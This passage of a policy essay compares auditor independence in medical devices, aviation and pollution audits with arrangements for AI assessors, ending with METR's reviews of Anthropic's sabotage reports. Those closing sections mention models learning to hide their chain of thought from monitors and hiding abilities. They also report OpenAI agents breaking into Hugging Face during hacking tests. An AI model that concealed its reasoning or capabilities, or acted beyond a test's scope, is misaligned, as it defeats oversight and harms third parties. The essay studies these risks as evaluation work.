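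This standard is weak because a certifier has to investigate only when it has evidence, and it can avoid having evidence by not looking for any. The Cour de cassation partly corrected this in May 2023. It held that the mismatch between gel ordered and implants made was an obvious anomaly in records the auditors admitted checking, and that it justified an unannounced visit. Under this ruling, certifiers are responsible for noticing what is in the documents they examine, but they may still have no duty to ask for the documents that would reveal a problem.

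In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015 (DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015)). The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that some 1,700 women would have had to pay back compensation if the 2015 ruling had stood. In 2021 the Paris appeal court ruled in favour of a group that, according to Euronews (2021), included 2,700 women.

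Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Cour de cassation's rulings of May 2023 had definitively confirmed TÜV's responsibility, while TÜV emphasised that the court had overturned all or part of several judgments and sent the case to another appeal court, in Lyon. In at least one of the rulings, the problem was that the lower court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, although it had also found that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

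Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a French appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555. That is a modest sum for each patient, but if a tenth of the 400,000 women received as much, the total would be about €660 million. Such a large potential bill should make certifiers more careful, although courts were still hearing disputes over TÜV's liability 14 years after the recall. An AI assessor's client can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing in the contract the checks the assessor must make whether or not anything looks suspicious.

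### Inspecting the certifiers

After the scandal, the European Commission asked EU states to reassess the notified bodies they had designated. By the end of 2012, nearly every country with bodies handling high-risk devices had done so and confirmed the designations, although at least eight countries had ordered corrections or narrowed what a body could certify.

From February 2013, teams of experts from the Commission and from other countries joined national authorities in assessing the notified bodies those authorities supervised. Participation was voluntary. By May 2014 the teams had covered 22 of the 23 countries that had such bodies, usually by assessing one body in each.

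The teams found between 5 and 20 non-conformities, or breaches of the requirements, at every body they assessed. In about half of the countries at least one of these was major, and the worst case had six. The European Commission lists the most common problems:

- The bodies lacked evidence that their staff were qualified.
- They did not review manufacturers' clinical evidence thoroughly enough.
- They sampled too few technical files, or sampled them badly, for medium-risk devices.

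All the bodies had to correct the faults to keep their designation. In serious cases the authorities temporarily suspended a body, restricted its work or made it reassess every certificate it had issued. One body lost its designation completely. Several others stopped certifying devices during 2013 without having had a joint assessment.

These results are not a failure rate for certificates, because a non-conformity is a fault in how a body works and the teams did not retest the devices it had approved. A missing diploma in a personnel file may mean that an assessor was unqualified or only that the papers were misfiled. One body per country is also a poor sample, especially in countries with many bodies. But weak reviews of clinical evidence are hard to dismiss as a filing problem, since this evidence is the main reason to believe that an implant works.

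Only 5 of the 22 bodies assessed between February 2013 and February 2014 had made any unannounced visits. Fourteen of the other 17 had the right to make them under their contracts, certificates or general terms, but had never used it. This was three years after the PIP recall, and the Commission had been asking for such visits since 2012. About half of the EU states had decided to wait for formal guidance before telling their certifiers to start. An unannounced visit costs a certifier money and may annoy a client who can move to a competitor, so it is not surprising that few wanted to go first.

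Certifiers became stricter, or at least withdrew more certificates. SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015) reports an industry survey in which notified bodies said they had withdrawn over 1,000 certificates in 2014, for reasons that included serious breaches and manufacturers' refusal to be audited. It is unclear how much of this was due to unannounced visits. WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, a reproduction of a 2014 Commission press release, says there was no reliable information on how many such visits had taken place or what effect they had.

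### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012, journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested the certifiers in a different way. They invented a metal hip implant, copying its design from a real one that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. In their file on the device, they reported that tests had shown it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. They planted this fault to see whether an assessor would find it or object to it.

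Undercover reporters presented a fake hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked what certification would cost. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the BMJ, says that its design passed as acceptable. Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Some bodies were willing to leave out crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study.

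The reporters also recorded some frank remarks. An official at a Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, but later said it fully complied with the law. A Slovak body offered to "cross the line" by advising on the application it would judge. A Hungarian body said that clients rarely if ever failed.

The test shows that a design with a documented danger could get through at least part of the process. It does not show how common this was, because the BMJ's announcement omits both the number of bodies that accepted the design and how the reporters chose the 14. Asking for a quote is an early step, at which sales staff may promise more leniency than their colleagues would later allow. A full assessment would have included a visit to the factory, which did not exist. The journalists also had an interest in publishing the worst remarks they heard.

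Still, a dishonest manufacturer needs only one lenient certifier. Suppose that each body has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous device, that their decisions are independent, and that a manufacturer can keep applying until one agrees. The chance that at least one of *n* bodies approves it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 14 bodies this comes to 77%, and with 70, about the number that existed in 2012, it is more than 99.9%. The 10% is an invented figure, and real certifiers' decisions would not be fully independent, since the same flaw would lead many of them to refuse. But the example shows why a market of mostly careful assessors can still give poor protection if the client chooses among them and nobody records the refusals.

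### The reforms

The Commission first responded with two measures in September 2013. One was a binding regulation under which a state could designate a notified body only after a joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other states. The other was a recommendation on how certifiers should work, which created no new rights or obligations (European Commission, 2013). The recommendation advised certifiers to visit factories unannounced and check samples from production. Where a manufacturer might be tempted to substitute a raw material, they should also compare how much of the material it had bought with the number of products it had made.

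A stricter law followed, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which has applied since May 2021. Several of its rules address failures in the PIP case or in the fake hip test:

- Certifiers must make unannounced visits, and must sample devices to verify that they match the technical file.
- They must rotate the members of an assessment team at suitable intervals.
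- People who did not carry out the assessment must make the final decision on it.
- The manufacturer must tell its certifier about reports of incidents. TÜV had argued that it was not entitled to receive these reports about PIP's implants.
- Certifiers must not advertise themselves as quicker, easier or less strict than others.
- They must record refused and withdrawn applications in a database that other certifiers can see, which makes it harder to shop around.

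Certifiers must also have better-qualified staff. According to Stange and Julian, the people they now employ have a university degree in medicine or natural science and more than four years' experience with the relevant technology. However, the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, so certifiers have the same incentive to attract clients as before, although the law tries to limit what they can do to win them.

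The database was also late. The Commission had expected it to be fully working and compulsory between 2022 and 2024, but later gave certifiers until 28 May 2026 to start using its certificates section.

### What the reforms cost

The new rules required every notified body to apply for designation again, and this took far longer than planned. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) gives an average of 1,041 days, although the most recent applicants needed 745 days. In October 2025 there were 51 designated bodies, only six of them new to the work, compared with more than 70 at the time of the fake hip test.

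Manufacturers had to get new certificates for their existing devices from this smaller group. By summer 2024 they had filed more than 26,000 applications, and the certifiers had issued about 8,900 certificates. Most certifications that cover both the quality system and the product now take 13 to 24 months. TÜV approved the design of PIP's implants in 19 days, so some of the extra time is presumably worthwhile.

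Manufacturers and the COVID-19 pandemic also contributed to the delays. The Commission found that manufacturers account for almost half of the time a certification takes. In its survey, 71% of certifiers said that more than half of the clinical reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. The pandemic disrupted site visits and delayed the law by a year. The shortage of certifiers for medical devices has since eased, and the Commission judges that their capacity is now comparable to that under the old rules. It is less sure about capacity for diagnostic tests, many more of which now need a certifier.

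Some manufacturers have withdrawn devices, especially those for small groups of patients, because certification costs more than the sales would bring in. To prevent worse shortages, the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. Because certification has been slow, devices that certifiers approved under the rules that failed in the PIP case have stayed on sale.

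It is harder to say whether devices have become safer. The European Commission reports no major safety crisis since the law took effect, but PIP's fraud went unnoticed for more than seven years, and the law has applied for less than six. There are also no good figures from before the reform to compare against. Fewer than 20% of respondents to a public consultation thought the law had contributed significantly to trust in the system. People with complaints are more likely to answer such consultations, so general opinion may be less negative.

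#### The proposal to loosen the rules

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify the law and reduce the burden on manufacturers. The notified bodies oppose some of these changes, and in an open letter in July 2026 they warned that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced factory inspections. The managing director of TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV inspection companies, says in the press release *Medizinprodukte* that many defects would then be discovered only after someone became suspicious or patients had already been harmed.

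The certifiers have a financial interest in this dispute, since inspections are part of their business, and the association says the proposal endangers their economic basis. They are nonetheless right about PIP, where suspicion came only after implants had ruptured. Their argument is also quite a change for the industry, which made almost no unannounced visits when they were optional. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband complained the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

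An AI regulator should expect similar pressure. If it sets high standards before enough assessors can meet them, developers will face long queues and have a good case for weakening the rules. The regulator could apply the requirement first to the most dangerous systems, and train assessors before it takes effect. It should also measure from the start how many problems assessors find, so that any later debate about cost can consider evidence of benefit.

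### Boeing and delegated certification

The US went further than the EU in delegating checks when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own engineers certify most parts of the 737 MAX. A good argument for this arrangement is that the engineers are there every day and can see documents that an outsider might not know to ask for. PIP would have found it much harder to hide its gel from someone who worked in its factory.

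The same aircraft showed the weakness of delegation. Its flight-control software had a new function, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before both fatal crashes. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of this deception, the FAA left MCAS out of the report that determined pilot training.

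The two pilots were dealing with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, so their deception does not show that the delegated engineers were dishonest. But the FAA was easier to mislead because it had handed over so much of the work, and the surveys mentioned earlier found that some of the engineers who might have reported problems were under pressure. An employee has more to lose by delaying an aircraft than a certifier has by refusing a certificate, because the employee risks their career and the certifier loses one client among many.

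TÜV's auditors were outsiders who made too little use of their access. Boeing's engineers had all the access they needed but depended on the company for their jobs. Some AI developers may offer regulators an arrangement like Boeing's, reasonably arguing that only their own staff understand the newest models. A regulator that accepts should itself choose the employees who do the assessments, let them report problems without going through their managers, and keep enough experts of its own to repeat some of their tests.

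## Deciding who picks, pays and can dismiss the assessor

Arthur Andersen, TÜV Rheinland and Boeing's engineers all depended on the company whose work they were checking, because it chose them, paid them and could dismiss them. Whoever sets up an AI assessment can give those powers to someone else. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India provides good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company loses these powers. There is much less evidence on who should hold them in AI assessments.

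### What an assessor gains by keeping quiet

In the invented case, the developer pays its assessor $2 million a year. Suppose that the assessor keeps 30% of this, or $600,000, as profit and expects to keep the client for five more years. Later profits are worth less than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the five years are worth

$600,000 × (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) / 0.1 ≈ $2.3 million

Now the assessor finds a serious problem. If an adverse report raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, the assessor gains half of the $2.3 million, or about $1.1 million, on average by keeping quiet. The risk is that someone later discovers the problem and learns that the assessor knew. If exposure would cost the assessor $10 million in damages and lost clients, honesty pays only when

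chance of exposure × $10 million > $1.1 million

which means a chance of more than about 11%.

Much harsher penalties would not help, because a small firm has little more to lose. This assessor's total revenue is $12 million, so at the same margin, five years of profit from all its clients are worth less than $14 million. Exposure can also be slow, as when PIP hid its industrial silicone for more than seven years. A seven-year delay cuts the present value of the $10 million loss to about $5.1 million, so the chance of exposure has to be above 22%.

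Many assessors would report the problem anyway, because they are honest or care about the risk. The calculation still helps compare arrangements, because it shows how each one changes the temptation to stay silent. An assessor whom the developer cannot dismiss gains nothing from that developer by staying silent. Having someone else repeat part of the work makes exposure more likely.

### The Gujarat experiment

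Gujarat, a state in western India, has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator could decertify auditors for false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

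Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

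- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

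#### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the backchecks. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

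The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming no false alarms, the published figures imply that ordinary auditors reported about 35% of the violations that backchecks would have found, and auditors under the new system about 86%.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. This difference is partly due to several extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

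The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reporting would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

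#### Why the auditors changed

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. Their skill was the same under both systems, so lack of independence explains much of the false reporting. A stricter comparison of the same firms that also allows for each plant's true pollution finds a difference in the same direction, but the result is less certain (p = 0.12).

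The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. There are hints that accuracy pay and backchecks each helped. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a backcheck became more accurate, even at plants under the old system. The researchers argue that the parts need each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and take a bribe as well. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

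Gujarat later adopted part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped to fund the experiment, says that the state began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees in January 2015. Plants now pay these fees themselves. In 2019 the regulator's officials were still checking the reports themselves instead of sending outside experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. The experiment can't show whether this cheaper version works. An AI regulator may be tempted to make the same choice, because drawing names at random costs almost nothing and repeating tests is expensive.

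#### How far the result applies to AI

Pollution is far easier to remeasure than AI risk. The Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement. Two skilled teams testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon may disagree just because one wrote better prompts, and no instrument can show which team is right. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second team, assessors might run only the tests they expected that team to run.

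A second team can still check whether the assessor ran the tests it reported and whether the logs support the results. This would catch the kind of fabrication common in Gujarat, but not tests that were honestly run but too weak. In the invented case, a 20% chance of a recheck is enough to make honesty the assessor's better option if every recheck exposes a concealed problem. If only half of rechecks expose the problem, the chance of exposure drops to 10%, just below the 11% needed.

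Random assignment works best when assessors are interchangeable. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms doing the same measurements, whereas AI has a handful of specialised organisations. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A regulator would have to draw from a separate list for each specialty, and some lists would have only one or two names. Assignments should last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for any field in which auditors need time to learn how a client works.

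### The options for AI

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund AI assessors. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but don't recommend any of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. The main options divide the powers to pick, pay and dismiss the assessor as follows.

| Arrangement | Who picks | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
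| Developer pays | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer, at a fixed price | Regulator |
| Pooled fund or levy | Fund or regulator | All developers, by a formula | Fund or regulator |
| Insurer pays | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer |
| Philanthropy | Assessor, if the developer agrees | Donors | Donors, or the developer by refusing access |
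| Government staff | Government | Taxpayers | Government |

#### The developer pays

Letting each developer hire its own auditor is the quickest option, since it needs no new law or institution. The six developers promised the White House they would do this. A developer may also share more with an assessor it has chosen and trusts.

The main risk is that careless assessors drive out careful ones, because an assessor who skips measurements can always charge less. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the White House scheme needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting those who do the work properly. The author's firm sells audits and would benefit from such rules, but Gujarat's prices support the argument.

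Evidence from credit ratings supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Developers can make this option safer by giving up some of their control. Stan reports that the six developers also aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Such a committee, rather than the executives, could choose and dismiss the auditor, as audit committees at US-listed companies have had to do since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The developer could also pay in advance. In 2008 the main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront, so that a company could not withhold the fee after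 seeing a rating it disliked.

A long contract that the developer cannot cancel would help even more. If the assessor in the invented case had three guaranteed years, an adverse report would put only the fourth and fifth years at risk. The assessor would then gain about $0.4 million by staying silent, instead of $1.1 million, and honesty would be more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeded 4%. The assessor might still go easy on this developer to attract others, and no contract with a single client can prevent that.

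#### A levy, with a regulator assigning assessors

Under a levy, every developer pays into a fund according to a formula, and a regulator or independent body uses the money to appoint assessors. This comes closest to the system in the Gujarat experiment and also resembles the levy that pays for most of the PCAOB's work.

Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than happens now. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues of who should audit advanced AI, uses an estimate of $25 billion for the US generative AI industry in 2024. A 0.1% levy on that would raise $25 million, enough for 12 audits at the invented price of $2 million each, or two for each of the six developers.

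Funding is therefore the easier part to arrange, although a compulsory levy needs a law and a voluntary one lets a developer leave after a bad report. The fee must also cover the cost of the work, which varies more between AI systems than between textile plants. If the fund pays too little, it will get poor audits like those Gujarat's plants used to buy. Developers would also put pressure on whoever assigns the assessors. The SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board even though the PCAOB gets most of its money from companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects.

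A regulator does not need to run a fund if it only assigns assessors and has each developer pay a fixed price. Gujarat does this now. The regulator still needs the power to make developers admit the assessor and share information. Otherwise, a developer can defeat the assignment by cooperating slowly.

#### Insurers pay

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it should want an accurate assessment more than a flattering one. Brundage and colleagues say this makes insurers "natural principals" for auditing. Two of the paper's many authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. American fire insurers set a precedent in the 1890s by supporting the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, although manufacturers later paid for its tests.

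An insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. Suppose a policy pays out at most $500 million and an AI system causes $50 billion of damage. The insurer bears 1% of the loss, so it has little reason to pay for an assessor who can tell a $5 billion disaster from a $50 billion one. Insurers can also exclude the worst risks from a policy. The developer usually chooses its insurer, so it can look for one with undemanding assessors, much as medical device manufacturers could look for a lenient certifier. Paying assessors through insurers seems best suited to frequent, moderate harms such as faulty code or leaked data, where insurers can learn from past claims.

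#### Philanthropy pays

A donor usually gains nothing from a clean report, and can pay for tests that no developer has asked for.

However, a non-profit assessor that refuses fees still needs developers' goodwill, because without access to their models it cannot do the work its donors pay for. Donors can also create the opposite bias. If they give mainly to organisations that find alarming results, an assessor may have a reason to exaggerate. Grants also end, and a few donors are an unreliable source of funding for audits that many developers will need every year.

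#### Government staff do the work

A developer cannot dismiss an assessor who is a civil servant, and a government can give its assessors security clearances and the legal right to enter a company. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies did more of it where the harm could be severe, the risks were poorly understood, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive, as in the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private auditors did more where there were many similar products or companies to check, as with radio equipment and company accounts.

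Stein and colleagues derive three steps from this for choosing an assessor. The first is to ask how critical the audit is, which depends on the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. The second is to ask who has enough capacity and the right skills, or could build them efficiently. The third is to match the job to a type of assessor. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks that require secret information or access to a model's inner workings. Private assessors could, under public oversight, check a developer's management and security and run standard tests that need only the model's answers.

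This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues describe how industries divide the work and assume that the division largely suits the risks, but they did not measure how good the audits were. They count aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, yet its regulator left most of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

Government staff can also be independent and still ineffective, as the SEC's examiners were in the Madoff case. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the experiment's funder, describes a second test in Gujarat, in which recently retired officials helped raise government inspections from about two to four a year per plant. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly.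 The researchers think that too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

The other obstacle is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU could need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, and that auditing for a single threat might take up to a dozen people. The UK's institute already has more than 100 technical staff, but its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Governments also hire slowly and struggle to match the salaries developers pay.

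A government can get around part of this shortage by picking and paying private specialists. Stein and colleagues call them "publicly-appointed" auditors and expect them to compete on quality, because the government decides whether to hire them again. They warn that many such auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest because they also do consulting. If consulting is banned, this is probably the best arrangement for testing the most dangerous capabilities until governments have enough experts of their own. For less critical work, a levy is better than direct payment, and a developer that pays directly should at least give up the power to cancel.

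### Limits on the share of income from one client

Accountants have rules on how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if a listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, an outside accountant must review the audit. After five years, the firm must normally resign. The UK's stricter standard requires a firm to give up a listed client whose fees regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income.

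The assessor in the invented case fails both tests, since this client provides $2 million of its $12 million income, or about 17%. It could continue for a while under the international code, with an outside review of its work. Under the British rule, it would have to turn the client down unless it expected its other income to grow quickly. It would need a total income of $20 million to bring this client's share down to 10%.

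AI assessors will find these limits hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. An assessor whose only income was equal fees from the six companies that made pledges to the White House would get 17% of it from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and ten to get down to 10%. Chinese developers could in principle be the extra clients, but Brundage and colleagues know of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Relying on one assessor for every developer would also be a problem, because any weakness in its methods would affect the whole industry.

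A strict limit on the share of revenue an assessor can earn from one client would favour large accounting and consulting firms, for which any AI developer is a minor client. Their size would not make them independent. Enron supplied only about 1% of Andersen's American revenue, but it was a very important client for the partner in charge and the Houston office. The limit should therefore apply to the office or team that does the work as well as to the whole firm.

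For AI, 15% is better as a trigger for safeguards than as a ban, at least for the next few years. An assessor above it could publish the figure, have an outsider review its conclusions before release and set a date for getting below the limit. It could lower the share without taking on another developer by working for governments, insurers or hospitals that buy AI systems. The safeguards should also apply to an assessor that charges nothing but relies heavily on one developer for access.

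### Rotation

Rotation rules limit how long an assessor may keep the same client. They are meant to stop the assessor from becoming too familiar with the client and to make the client less valuable, since an assessor who must leave soon has fewer future fees to protect. In the invented case, an assessor with one year left instead of five would gain about $0.27 million by keeping quiet, and would earn more by being honest once the chance of exposure exceeded 3%. A new assessor may also notice problems the old one had come to accept. EY audited Wirecard for about a decade, and TÜV Rheinland certified PIP for more than 12 years.

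Gujarat's experience shows that rotating auditors is not enough. Its old system barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance. Plants chose each new auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work at other plants.

Rotation can also reduce competence for a time. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that Italian companies' audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a forced change than later in the new auditor's term. The EU now generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, though countries may allow longer. In the US, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of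 compulsory rotation of firms when Congress was debating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress required only the lead partners to rotate, every five years.

A three-year learning period would be far too long in AI, where a developer may release several generations of models in that time. There may also be no second assessor with the right skills. It makes more sense to keep the same organisation for a fixed term of perhaps three to five years, change the people who lead the work during that term, and let someone other than the developer choose the successor. The outgoing team should hand over its tests and notes so that its successor does not have to start again.

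### Bans on consulting work

An assessor that also advises the developer may have to judge its own advice, and it has more income to lose. If the developer in the invented case bought another $2 million a year of consulting at the same profit margin, the assessor would gain about $2.3 million by staying silent, and would be better off financially reporting honestly only if the chance of exposure exceeded 23%. The EU bans auditors from selling certain services to listed companies they audit, with a list similar to the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and generally caps fees for other services at 70% of the average audit fee.

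Research on whether consulting corrupts audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies which bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign that they had adjusted their accounts. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link, among companies in financial trouble, between these fees and whether the auditor warned that the company might fail. Neither study was an experiment, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that affect their accounts.

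The case for a ban therefore rests more on the incentive than on measured harm. It is still a good case in AI, because an assessor can easily end up giving advice. A team that finds a way around a safeguard is often the best qualified to repair it, and the developer may offer to pay for the repair. If the team accepts, it will be testing its own work in the next assessment.

A complete ban on advice would waste scarce expertise, and no assessor can explain a failure without giving some idea of how to fix it. A workable rule would let the assessor describe the problem in full and test the developer's repair, but not design the repair or sell the developer any other service during the assessor's term. A specialist who prefers to help build safeguards can do so for one developer and assess another, provided the two do not share the system in question.

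## Checking how today's AI assessors are tied to developers

METR, the best-known private assessor of AI, charges developers nothing, so rules about fees hardly affect it. But it still depends on developers for access and uses a lot of computing power that they provide free. Other assessors employ people who used to work for a developer or may still own its shares. Some of these ties are easy to find and end, but others are hard to separate from the expertise that makes an assessor worth hiring.

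### Who the assessors are and who funds them

METR is an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and from the UK AI Security Institute, which is also an assessor. It also earns a little by advising the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

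METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described it in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* as open to such donations if none came from senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of METR's funding. Accountants start to worry about financial dependence at 15%.

According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks clients for a fair market price. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in the client from the evaluation. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular answer, but Apollo still has the usual financial reason to want the next contract.

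Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so a developer could stop sending models. Government assessors also answer to politicians, who may want AI companies to invest in their country.

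The field also includes specialists such as SecureBio and Redwood Research, a non-profit that often works with METR. Commercial security companies take part too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. Newer entrants include Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models, and AVERI, which promotes auditing standards.

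### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic set the scope by asking METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and redactions. The review took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Besides the unredacted report, METR saw a critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling on the model's autonomy.

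METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusion would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Anthropic filled in the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and by publication METR had interviewed one person. One interview is a weak check, especially since people with something awkward to report may not volunteer.

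Asking for details worked better. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first answered that pressure from such training had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

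METR still agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. Anthropic had the right to review the text for confidential information but changed nothing.

The next review, of Claude Opus 4.6, was quicker. METR received the report on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later and published on 12 March. The model was already on the market, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release it. METR (2026) treated several weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence, and said it would have been less confident without it.

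METR (2026) needed no special access for one finding, which it drew from a document Anthropic had already published. Anthropic's report relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers when someone followed up. METR was unsure how much pressure they had felt, and recommended a more rigorous test than a staff survey.

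These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a developer it depends on, but weaker evidence that it would publish a conclusion the developer badly wanted to suppress, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main claim both times.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had proposed the day before for any such incident, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

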